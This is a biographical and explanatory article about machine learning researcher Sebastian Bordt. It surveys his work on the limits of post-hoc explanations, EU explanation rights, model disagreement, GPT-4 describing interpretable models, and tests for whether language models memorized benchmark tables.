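# Sebastian Bordt: career and research on machine learning explanations and language models

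## Education, doctorate and present post

Sebastian Bordt is a postdoctoral machine learning researcher at the University of Tübingen in Germany, in the group of Ulrike von Luxburg, professor for the theory of machine learning. He is known for his work on explanation algorithms, which are meant to tell people why a program decided as it did, and on large language models. As a doctoral student he studied explanation algorithms and argued that they often cannot do what lawmakers want from them. Since 2023 he has mostly studied large language models, especially what they memorize from their training text and how quickly they forget it.

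Bordt received a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the Technical University of Munich in 2013 and a master's in 2016, followed by a master's in economics from LMU Munich in 2017. His online CV lists the Munich Graduate School of Economics from 2017 to 2019, with the remark "no degree". In 2019 he started a doctorate in computer science at the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, with von Luxburg as his advisor. He interned at Microsoft Research in Redmond in 2023. The University of Tübingen accepted his dissertation, *Explainable Machine Learning and its Limitations*, on 27 September 2023 and published it that November.

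Bordt stayed in the same group as a postdoc. His university staff page still listed this post in May 2026, and there is no sign of a later move. Much of his funding comes from the German Research Foundation through a Cluster of Excellence (a large, centrally funded research consortium) called "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science". The cluster supported him as a doctoral student, and he also credits it in his recent papers on language models. Von Luxburg is one of the cluster's two speakers, according to its blog, Machine Learning for Science.

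Von Luxburg's group works on the theory of algorithms already in use, looking for their hidden assumptions and trying to prove when they can be trusted. In her list of publications, she names explainable machine learning as her main current topic. One University of Tübingen project, *Theoretical guarantees for explainable machine learning*, seeks proofs for a single class of explanation methods. Bordt has stayed involved in this work, and her list includes their joint preprints on explanations and on the EU's AI Act from as late as 2026.

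### Two early papers

Bordt's first conference paper, *Recovery Guarantees for Kernel-based Clustering under Non-parametric Mixture Models* (Vankadara, Bordt and colleagues, 2021), is typical of the group. Clustering sorts unlabelled data points into groups, and the paper studies when a popular family of clustering methods finds the right ones. These methods use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are, and practitioners like them because they can find groups with irregular shapes. Earlier guarantees mostly assumed that every group follows a known form such as the bell curve, which is rarely true of the data in question. Vankadara and colleagues assumed only that each point comes from one of several unknown distributions. The task is then to work out which distribution each point came from.

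The groups can be recovered only if there is some gap between them, and the result concerns how large that gap must be. For any ratio of the distance between two groups to the spread within them, there is a mixture with at least that ratio on which kernel k-means still fails with high probability. The method minimizes a total over all points, so splitting one big, loose group can lower the total more than keeping a tiny remote group separate. Kernel versions of hierarchical linkage, the k-center method and a k-means variant that picks its starting points as far apart as possible all recover the groups once the gap exceeds four times the largest distance from any point to the center of its own group. Vankadara and colleagues also showed that the factor of four cannot be reduced for linkage and the k-means variant.

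These statements describe what happens as the sample grows without limit. The condition also refers to the true groups, which users do not know, so they cannot simply check it on a dataset before choosing a method.

The second paper is much closer to Bordt's later concerns. It began in 2020 as *When Humans and Machines Make Joint Decisions*, according to dblp's *Sebastian Bordt*, and appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2022. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2020) consider cases where a program advises and a person decides, such as a risk score for a judge or an alarm that warns a doctor of a coming cardiac arrest. They treat these cases as a game between two players who want the same thing and both have to learn, whereas researchers usually treat them as a prediction problem with one decision maker.

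For example, a bank might use a machine to help screen loan applications. In each round, the machine receives some facts about the applicant, such as payment history, and sends a recommendation to the loan officer. The officer also has facts of her own, perhaps from talking with the applicant, and she alone decides. Both then observe the decision and how well it turned out, measured as a reward between 0 and 1. They never observe how the other decision would have turned out, which makes this a "bandit" problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler learns only about the machine he has just played.

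The players face two obstacles, private information and opacity. The machine does not see what the officer sees, and the officer may not see everything the machine sees. Opacity in the model means that neither player knows which decision rules the other can choose from, so the machine cannot work out what the officer would have done with different advice.

Performance is measured by regret, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with the pair of rules that works best together. $K$ is the number of possible decisions, $N_1$ the number of rules available to the machine and $N_2$ the number available to the human. The last column below evaluates the formulas for 100,000 loan applications, two possible decisions, two possible recommendations and 100 rules on each side. The largest possible loss in this example is 100,000.

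| Situation | Regret at most | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| No private information, no opacity | $\sqrt{2TK\ln(N_1N_2)}$ | about 1,900 |
| Both obstacles, players try every pair of rules | of order $\sqrt{TN_1N_2}$ | about 32,000, times a constant |
| Both obstacles, human tells the machine which rule to use | $\sqrt{2TKN_1\ln(N_1N_2)}$ | about 19,000 |
| Both obstacles, but the two learning problems are independent | $\sqrt{8T\max\{K,\lvert R\rvert\}\ln(\max\{N_1,N_2\})}$, with $\lvert R\rvert$ possible recommendations | about 2,700 |

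If the number of rules is inside the logarithm, a player can compare many rules at once, and going from 100 rules to 10,000 raises the player's regret by a factor of about 1.4. Otherwise, the player has to use trial and error, and the same increase multiplies the regret by ten. The central theorem shows that with either private information or opacity alone, the worst-case regret is at least a constant times $\sqrt{TN_1}$. This lower bound holds even if the officer has nothing left to learn and follows one fixed rule, and however much information the machine may include in its recommendation.

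The simple method in the third row of the table comes close to that limit. The human keeps a weight for every pair of human and machine rules, draws a rule for the machine according to those weights, and acts on the machine's advice. She then uses the reward to re-score every pair that includes that machine rule. Developers already do something like this when they build a few candidate models from old data and test which one works best with real doctors. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that one can hardly do better without further assumptions.

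But further assumptions help a lot. The fourth row applies when one machine rule beats another by the same margin whatever the human does. This is true of a fixed procedure that assigns each case either to the doctor or to the machine. It is also true of any setup that treats the human as someone who never learns, and Bordt and von Luxburg point out that much of the earlier literature had made such an assumption without stating it. Ordinary loan screening, where the machine gives a yes-or-no answer and a person who is still learning reviews it, does not obviously meet the condition. They conjecture that it is about as hard as the general problem, but have no proof.

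I would not read the numbers as forecasts for a real bank, since they are worst-case guarantees for two perfectly rational players.

 

Bordt and von Luxburg acknowledge that no loan officer could carry out the algorithm's updates. In medicine, experimenting freely on live cases is also usually unacceptable, so the learning would have to happen in controlled studies before deployment.

### Explaining a refused loan

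In that model, the machine's recommendation can take any form, including an explanation of its own prediction. Most of Bordt's doctoral work is about explanations, and the example of a refused loan is enough to introduce the vocabulary. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an article for the general public by Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), uses the same example, in which a customer refused a loan by a bank manager feels entitled to ask why.

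Suppose the bank scores applicants with a black-box model, one whose learned function is too complex for a person to read directly. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.50. The average applicant scores 0.55, and this one scores 0.42. The bank's staff can look at every number inside the model and still be unable to tell the customer why the bank refused the loan, so they run a second algorithm that produces a post-hoc explanation, an account of the decision made after the fact.

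The explanation could be a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the prediction: debts −0.15, income −0.04, years in the present job +0.06. These add up to −0.13, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average. Or it could be a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to change for the decision to be different. For instance, the applicant would have got the loan with debts of 6,000 euros instead of 9,000.

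The bank could also do without the black box and use a generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM adds up one curve per feature:

$$\text{score} = f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debts}) + f_3(\text{years in job})$$

Anyone can plot the three curves and read off how 9,000 euros of debt affects the score, and this effect is the same for every applicant. But a plain sum cannot represent combined effects, such as debt that counts more heavily against people with low incomes.

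The first part of the dissertation deals with the learning problem between human and machine. In the second, Bordt argues that post-hoc explanations of single decisions cannot provide the transparency intended in the draft of the EU's AI Act. The third is a mathematical study of Shapley values, a popular basis for feature attributions, and of their connection with GAMs.

### Language models and present interests

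Bordt's later papers require some background on language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make it better at predicting the next token. They then train the resulting base model further, on much less data, to follow instructions, solve particular kinds of tasks or avoid harmful answers. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) note that developers often treat these two stages as separate problems, sometimes with different teams, and choose the base model that predicts text best without considering how well it will learn in the second stage.

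On his homepage, Bordt calls most of his current work "empirical language model research" and says he is interested in the learning dynamics of both stages. In slides for an August 2025 talk in Tübingen, he asked about pretraining, "How does it work that we get such a powerful foundation model?"

Bordt's homepage also lists an interest in how academic research can stay relevant while the demand for computing power keeps growing. The cleanest way to find out how a piece of training data affects a model is to train the model with and without it, but a university group can rarely afford to train even one sizeable model to answer a single question. To address this, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, conduct ten experiments in one training run and suggest that researchers pool their resources and share such runs.

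Bordt seems to have made no public statement specifically about AI safety or AI risk outside his papers. The closest thing in his Bluesky posts from December 2024 to December 2025 is a repost of a spoof website, the "Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers".

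## What explanations of machine decisions can and cannot show, 2022 to 2026

### Explanations between opponents

A bank that has to explain a refused loan has little reason to give the applicant grounds for a complaint. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this an adversarial context, because the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. In a cooperative context, such as a company building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, everyone wants the system to work well. Bordt and colleagues do not object to post-hoc explanations in cooperative contexts, but consider them "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial ones.

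The argument starts from why people want explanations. A loan applicant may want to know whether she can trust the bank's system, whether she can contest the decision, or how to do better next time. A false explanation does not help with any of these. People can check a human expert's explanations over the years, and an expert who misleads them loses their trust. The applicant may get only one explanation, so the bank risks much less by misleading her.

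Even an honest bank could not give the one true reason, because for a complicated black box there usually isn't one. One reason is that the model may lack relevant data. If a diagnostic model uses patients' ages but not their smoking habits, no explanation of its output can include smoking, and one might wrongly point to age. But even the question of how the model arrived at its answer usually has no single correct explanation, because an explanation algorithm has to reduce a complicated function to a few numbers, and there are many sensible ways to do that. For example, neither SHAP nor LIME, another popular feature attribution method, is more correct than the other. LIME measures how the prediction changes close to the applicant's own data, while SHAP compares the applicant with a reference population.

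The bank can therefore choose the explanation algorithm, its settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary (which separates approvals from refusals), and the reference dataset. Bordt and colleagues use small public datasets to show how much each choice can affect the explanation.

To show how the choice of algorithm affects an explanation, Bordt and colleagues trained a model on Adult-Income, a dataset with 12 facts about each person from the 1994 US census. They then ran four explanation algorithms, two of them versions of SHAP, on the model's prediction for the same person. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, put capital gains first. Bordt and colleagues argue that although the methods may measure different things, the bank gets to decide what to measure.

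A single algorithm can also give the bank many explanations to choose from. On the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. An algorithm can look for the closest one, but the bank decides how to measure closeness and could also pick whichever explanation draws the least attention to a feature it would rather not discuss.

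The decision boundary matters because models with quite different boundaries can be about equally accurate. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On the German Credit dataset, two models had test accuracies of 76% and 74%, but for a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. The SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy on a breast cancer dataset were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

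A constructed example with two groups of people, which one can think of as men and women, illustrates the fourth choice, the reference dataset. When SHAP compared a person with everyone instead of only her own group, almost all the attribution moved from one feature to the other.

These experiments show that a bank has some choice in how it explains a decision. They don't show how often explanations disagree in practice, let alone that banks exploit this.

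To check whether the bank's explanations are related to its decisions, an outside examiner would need to submit made-up applications and see what the model decides. With that access she no longer needs the explanations, because she can run a dataset of her own choosing through the model and measure directly whether it discriminates. The source code and training data would help her catch deliberate tampering, but she could not use them to determine which of many defensible explanations is right.

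This argument is strong for regulators but weaker for the applicant, who cannot query the bank's model and has only the explanation. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can learn from queries alone and whether she would have the resources for a full inspection. If society does not want to give the operators of black boxes any discretion, they see no alternative to banning black boxes and using interpretable models. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this.

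### What EU law now requires

In 2022 the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the paper left open whether the Act would require explanations or only some general transparency. It also left open whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gave people a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding in the way its articles are.

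The final Act does contain such a right. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) review the provisions in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, a preprint that Bordt co-wrote. Under Article 86, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, and applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, unless other EU law already provides the right. A separate article still requires only that high-risk systems be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. Its wording is nearly the same as in the draft, which Bordt and colleagues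 had found too vague. After an amendment, that article applies from December 2027 to systems on the list and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

The GDPR question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a clear example of an adversarial context. The case began with a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An operator had turned a customer down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. But according to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the agency gave her showed a very good credit standing.

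The judges held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the customer can understand, so a complex formula or a list of every computing step is not enough. The press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so a company with a hundred of them to choose from could still pick a convenient one. If the company pleads trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This at least lets an outsider see the material, although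 the authority or court is deciding on access, not testing the model.

### How SHAP splits a prediction

SHAP produced much of the evidence in the 2022 paper. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) worked out what SHAP values contain. One can write any function as a sum of a constant, a part for each feature alone, a part for each pair of features, and so on. A feature's SHAP value is its own part plus half of every part it shares with one other feature, a third of every part it shares with two others, and so on.

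Take the model $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with two independent features that are zero on average. The last term is an interaction, a combined effect that a plain GAM leaves out. SHAP gives half of it to each feature, so the value for feature 1 is

$$\Phi_1 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2$$

A second-order explanation lists the interaction separately:

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Prediction | SHAP: feature 1 | SHAP: feature 2 | Second order: feature 1 | Second order: feature 2 | Second order: interaction |
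|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −2) | −3 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

Feature 1 equals 1 in every row, but its SHAP value falls from 1.5 to 0.5 to 0. Someone looking at the last row might conclude that the feature is irrelevant, although lowering it from 1 to 0 would raise the prediction from −3 to −2. For the first row, the model $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$, which has no interaction, gives the same two SHAP values, so nobody could tell from them which model the bank uses.

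Bordt and von Luxburg define a family of explanations called n-Shapley values, which list interactions among up to *n* features. Ordinary SHAP values are the case *n* = 1. If *n* equals the number of features, the explanation describes the function completely, as a GAM with every possible interaction. It is also nearly unreadable, because ten features can produce 1,023 separate parts.

They also prove that SHAP exactly recovers the curves of a GAM without interactions. For the commonly used version of SHAP, this holds even if the features are correlated. In a test on US census data, values from the standard SHAP software lay almost exactly on the curve of a trained GAM. SHAP is therefore most faithful for models that people could have read directly. Across four datasets, plain GAMs did fairly well against more complicated models, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with very high-order interactions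 tended to be less accurate. High-order interactions are also hard to measure. With enough samples, the researchers could precisely estimate an interaction among three features, but could only detect the presence of one among seven.

Bordt also worked on explanations of image classifiers. Gradient-based explanations highlight the pixels where a small change would affect the output most. In 2023 he presented *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, written with Uddeshya Upadhyay, Zeynep Akata and von Luxburg, at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR, according to von Luxburg's publication list. The manifold in the title is the small region of all possible pixel combinations that look like real images. The 2022 paper on adversarial contexts had already considered what a model does outside the region of realistic data, because many explanation methods evaluate the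 model there. An operator can change the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, and with it the explanations, without changing any real decisions.

### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, turn from banks to the research field itself. In this position paper, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, they argue that researchers keep inventing explanation algorithms without saying what anyone should use them for. They propose to treat explanations as statistics. The mean reduces a whole distribution to one number, and SHAP likewise reduces a model to a short list of numbers. Formally, a statistic of a function takes the function $f$, a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a data point $x$, and returns $k$ numbers:

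$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

Error rates and fairness measures also fit this definition, so calling a statistic an explanation does not make it useful. To be useful, the statistic needs an interpretation. It has to capture a question people already have, and the link between the two has to be clear.

Nobody can strictly prove such a link, because the everyday question is not a mathematical object, but there can be good evidence for it. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several very different definitions of computability that turned out to be equivalent, which suggests that they all captured the same idea. Feature attribution methods are all meant to identify which features were important, but they give different answers, so they cannot all have captured the same idea. Counterfactual explanations pass the test because it is clear which question they answer.

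People misread even statistics that have a clear interpretation. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis (for example, that a drug has no effect) is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues therefore think it unsurprising that people misread explanations, many of which have no valid interpretation. Some people have taken a zero attribution for a protected feature such as sex as a sign that a model is fair. Bordt and colleagues say that anyone who wants to know whether a model is fair should use a fairness measure, and that papers on new explanation methods should state which questions the method can answer.

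Bordt and colleagues briefly extend the argument to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how neural networks work internally. Much of it is literally statistics, because researchers record a network's internal activations and look for patterns in them. Post-hoc methods apply the same statistic to every model, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually look for a statistic that reveals something about one particular model. Once they find one, they too have to say what question they are using it to answer. Bordt and colleagues think these researchers have sometimes done so well, for example when a probe (a simple model trained on the activations) tracks something people can recognise.

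The main rival view is that an algorithm's explanation should resemble the account a person gives of her own behaviour. According to Bordt and colleagues, few papers state this view openly, but it underlies the field's hopes for trust, general understanding and collaboration between people and machines. They consider the resemblance superficial. They have more sympathy for researchers who want to design explanations around the people who will use them, because both groups start from human questions. But they expect most explanations, apart from counterfactuals, to be useful mainly to experts. That expectation is in tension with the Court of Justice's ruling that the customer herself must be able to understand the explanation. If they are correct, most of the popular explanation algorithms are unlikely to satisfy that right.

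### When an explanation carries information

A counterfactual can have a clear meaning and still give little information. A loan applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with 14,000 dollars in her account, but not what would happen with 15,000. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues, including Bordt, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. If the applicant knows only that the bank's function is differentiable (roughly, smooth), neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees, and so are anchors, which are rules stating that all cases with certain features get the same answer. The researchers take this as a rigorous rejection of the idea that every model can be explained. A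 particular bank's model may still be simple enough to explain, and the paper derives conditions under which explanations become informative, but the applicant can't tell from the explanation whether those conditions hold.

The explanation cards from the 2026 preprint are meant to show an applicant how far she can rely on the advice she is given. In its example, a 32-year-old has 4,000 dollars in her account and is told she needs 14,000. She plans to save 5,000 a year and reapply at 34. With a complicated model, she can't be certain that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, or that having more than 14,000 would not hurt. Günther and colleagues made a card for a decision tree trained on German credit data, which advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant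 does not open a checking account. Housing makes no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the decision. They also prove that a counterfactual is informative if it holds throughout some region around it.

Their card for SHAP is more technical. Suppose a doctor wants to understand a model's prediction that a patient has heart disease, and the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients. The model would not necessarily predict a higher risk if the patient were older. In one example the prediction fell, because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of all the other features. The card therefore uses the 50 most similar patients to show how much the prediction can change. If the range is very wide, the doctor should not read the plot as a description of the model's predictions.

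The bank would still write the card and choose the counterfactual, so the conflict of interest from 2022 remains. But the claims on a card are specific enough for an examiner with access to the model to check. User studies, which Günther and colleagues leave to future work, would have to show whether applicants and doctors make fewer mistakes with the cards.

### Models that disagree about a person

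Even a perfect explanation of the bank's model would not show that another, equally good model might have approved the loan. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, again including Bordt, want providers to measure such disagreement between models (*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026). They point out that the Act calls for information on accuracy for "specific persons", and not just on average. The Act does not say how to choose these persons, and providers need to give users this information only "when appropriate". They suggest covering everyone the system judges, and acknowledge that some of their advice goes beyond what the law requires.

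Their measure is the conflict ratio. A provider trains many models, keeps those that are nearly as accurate as the best one, and counts how many predict each outcome for a given person. The ratio is the share of models in the minority:

$$c(x) = \frac{\min\{n_0(x),\, n_1(x)\}}{n_0(x)+n_1(x)}$$

If 150 of 200 models approve a loan and 50 refuse it, the conflict ratio is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, where a randomly chosen model is equally likely to approve or refuse the loan. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that a person review cases with a high ratio.

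Training every possible model is usually infeasible, but a few hundred can be enough to show how much models disagree if each is trained on a different random resample of the data. In an experiment with artificial data, where the true answer was known, 200 models trained this way came close to it, while 10,000 models trained on identical data missed much of the disagreement. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, 500 models disagreed on 48% of the people. An exhaustive search, which is feasible only for very simple models, found more than two million models that disagreed on 52%.

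The figures depend on how close in accuracy two models must be to count as comparable. In the experiment with artificial data and another with US employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed a gap of ten percentage points, so a model with 68% accuracy could count as comparable to one with 77.6%. A bank could fairly object that it would never have used the weaker model, and a stricter limit would probably reveal less conflict. The ratio can also understate conflict, since a ratio of zero may only mean that the provider did not train enough different models, or that a different type of model would have disagreed.

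## Work with Microsoft Research on language models and tables, 2023 to 2024

During his 2023 internship in Redmond, Bordt worked with Microsoft researchers Rich Caruana and Harsha Nori, who build the kind of interpretable model that his paper on adversarial contexts had named as the alternative to black boxes. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues published a generalized additive model (GAM) that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. Nori was the first author of the 2019 paper on InterpretML, an open-source package for training interpretable models. Microsoft's explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves from many small decision trees. According to the software's description, *Package {interpret}*, EBMs are as accurate as popular black-box methods.

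The collaboration produced two papers in which a language model reads an EBM and two on whether language models have memorized the tables used to test them.

### Describing a model curve by curve

In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues had GPT-4 describe an explainable boosting machine (EBM) trained on data from pneumonia patients. Each curve in an EBM is a step function, so a list of intervals and values describes it exactly. The age curve, for example, starts at −0.467 for patients aged 18 to 50 and ends at 0.503 for those over 88. These values are in log-odds, so positive numbers raise the predicted risk of death and negative numbers lower it.

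The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of the task and one such list at a time, and asked it to summarize each curve. They then put the summaries into a final prompt and asked for a description of the whole model. This works because the model can be split into separate curves, unlike a black-box model. The complete pneumonia model takes up 43,592 tokens, more than GPT-4 could process at once in 2023, but its longest curve takes up only 2,345.

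They also prompted GPT-4 to point out anything surprising. Its answer was that the predicted risk falls at very high levels of creatinine, which usually indicate worse health. The answer included two possible reasons: there may be few such patients in the data, or they may have received more aggressive treatment. If the second is correct, a hospital that used the model to decide who needs care might send home patients who need treatment to survive. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful. But this was a single answer, and the researchers did not measure how often GPT-4 missed real problems or raised false alarms. They also did not test the repairs mentioned in the paper's title.

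One answer that Lengerich and colleagues marked as correct is wrong. When they asked about the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 converted the age curve's value of 0.29 into a 57.2% probability of dying. But the curve contains only the contribution of age. The EBM adds this to a baseline and the contributions of all the other features before converting the total into a probability. GPT-4's method would give a 50% chance of dying to any patient whose age made no difference to the prediction.

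The group released its software as TalkToEBM, which turns the curves into text, drops minor details to save tokens and sends the prompts to a language model. Its PyPI page includes an example from Spaceship Titanic, an invented dataset about passengers who may end up in another dimension. GPT-4's output correctly describes how a passenger's home planet affects the chances of ending up there, then adds the speculation that people from Earth might have "more effective protective measures".

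In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues tested some of GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's basic skills on 31 curves. GPT-4 read the right value in 64 of 75 attempts and found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 curves. The researchers then added an upside-down copy of every curve and asked which curves only rise or only fall. GPT-4 recognized 11 of the 12 that do, but also picked 9 of the other 50, and most of those 9 came close to only rising or only falling. On the same tasks, GPT-3.5 read only 3 values correctly, found 9 of the largest jumps and recognized 2 of the 12 curves.

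A language model might also ignore the curve and repeat what it learned about the subject in training. To check this, Bordt and colleagues took a model of survival on the real Titanic and swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 reported that being male improved the odds of survival and called this counterintuitive. Its description also changed when they flipped the curves of a model for iris flowers. They call this evidence "far from conclusive". In the earlier paper, when asked about a pneumonia model it had not been shown, GPT-3.5 described five surprising effects, while GPT-4 replied that it could not see any graphs.

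### Four tests for memorization

The pneumonia data had never been public, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorized it. But many of the tables that researchers use to evaluate language models are widely available online. If a model was trained on the evaluation data, a problem called data contamination, a good score may only reflect memorization. Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2023) presented tests for contamination at a workshop of the NeurIPS conference. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Elephants Never Forget*, a paper for the language modeling conference COLM.

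Most public tables exist as CSV files, which are plain text with one row per line. The four tests check whether a model can reproduce parts of such a file exactly:

- **Header test:** the model gets the first few rows of the file and has to continue with the next ones.
- **Row completion test:** the model gets several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to produce the row that follows.
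- **Feature completion test:** the model gets a single row in which one nearly unique value is missing, such as a passenger's name, and has to fill it in.
- **First token test:** the model gets the same prompt as for row completion, but only the first token of its answer counts. The researchers compare its accuracy with that of a simple statistical predictor.

GPT-4 had the following results on five popular datasets and on Spaceship Titanic, which came out in 2022. A dash means the test does not suit the dataset.

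| Dataset | Header | Rows completed | Unique values completed | First token right (simple predictor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | pass | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 | – |
| Iris | pass | 125 of 136 | – | 96% (50%) |
| Wine | pass | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 | – |
| Diabetes | pass | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 | 38% (25%) |
| Adult | pass | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 27% (26%) |
| Spaceship Titanic | fail | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 | – |

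A clear pass proves memorization because the rows contain random values. Nobody can work out a stranger's exact blood pressure from the rows above it, so a model that keeps getting such values right must have seen them. But the Iris dataset has many near-duplicate rows, and a model can get some of them right by chance, so Bordt and colleagues assessed each score by hand, taking into account how predictable the dataset is.

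A failed test is much weaker evidence than a passed one, because the model may have memorized data that the prompt did not bring out. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4 responded that it did not know the column names of FICO, a credit dataset that people can download only after registering. It listed them correctly after Bordt and colleagues gave it examples of the same task with other datasets. A model may also have learned from a table without storing its rows.

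Adult, the census dataset, seems to be such a case. GPT-4 had memorized its first rows but could not complete a single random one. The researchers suspect this is because programmers often print the first rows of a table in notebooks they publish online. Both GPT models could also generate new rows in which the features were related much as in the real data. The workshop paper therefore distinguishes memorization from knowledge of a dataset (such as its column names) and from learning its statistical patterns. Good predictions on a dataset that a model has learned from but not memorized may be legitimate.

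### The same data in four formats

To find out how much memorization inflates scores, Bordt and colleagues used few-shot learning, which means putting some solved examples in the prompt and asking the model to solve a new one. Each prompt contained 20 rows with their answers and one row without. The researchers presented every dataset in four formats:

1. **Original:** the values are exactly as in the CSV file, and the prompt names the dataset.
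2. **Perturbed:** the numbers differ by about 1%, and made-up values replace names and ID numbers. The prompt still names the dataset.
3. **Task:** the columns and categories also have new names with the same meaning, most numbers have two decimal places, and the prompt describes only the task.
4. **Statistical:** the columns are called X1, X2 and so on, and all values are numbers on a common scale.

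A conventional algorithm finds the problem about equally hard in every format. If a language model does worse on the perturbed data, it was probably relying on having recognized the original. These are GPT-4's accuracies on the five memorized datasets, next to those of logistic regression, a simple standard method that gives each feature a weight:

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical | Logistic regression |
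|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Adult | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wine | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Iris | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Bordt and colleagues write that GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of these five datasets in the original format, but in their table it leads only on Titanic and Iris. In the task format it leads only on Titanic, by less than the margin of error. On five novel datasets, for which the tests found no memorization, GPT-4 never beat logistic regression with the original data, and its accuracy barely changed across the first three formats. On ACS Income, which other researchers had designed to resemble Adult, its accuracy in those formats was 0.78, 0.78 and 0.77.

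GPT-4's accuracy on the memorized datasets fell by about six percentage points on average from the original format to the task format, and Titanic accounts for half of that drop. Adult lost only two points, about as little as the novel datasets, which fits with GPT-4 not having memorized random rows from it. The evidence that memorization can badly distort a score is strong, but most of it comes from a few small, famous datasets.

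The drop from the task to the statistical format has a different cause, because it also occurs on novel data such as ACS Income, where accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Without column names and familiar units, GPT-4 could no longer use general knowledge, for example that people with more education tend to earn more.

A synthetic test measured how well the models learn from examples alone. The researchers drew $d$ random features $x$ for each case and a hidden list of weights $z$, and set the answer to "yes" whenever

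$$x^\top z \geq 0$$

With two features and 20 examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as logistic regression. As the number of features grew, their accuracy fell faster than that of the conventional methods. With eight features, GPT-3.5 hardly improved as the researchers added examples. GPT-4 kept improving, but with 200 examples it only matched a method that copies the answer of the most similar example, and still trailed logistic regression. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the models' decent results on novel tables came largely from world knowledge.

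Bordt and his co-authors acknowledge that they usually did not know whether, or in what form, the models had seen each dataset. It would have been better to insert datasets into the training text at random, and Bordt did something close to this in later experiments. The GPT-4 version used for the accuracy figures was also trained on data up to December 2023, so it could have seen some of the "novel" datasets, although it did no better on the memorization tests than older versions.

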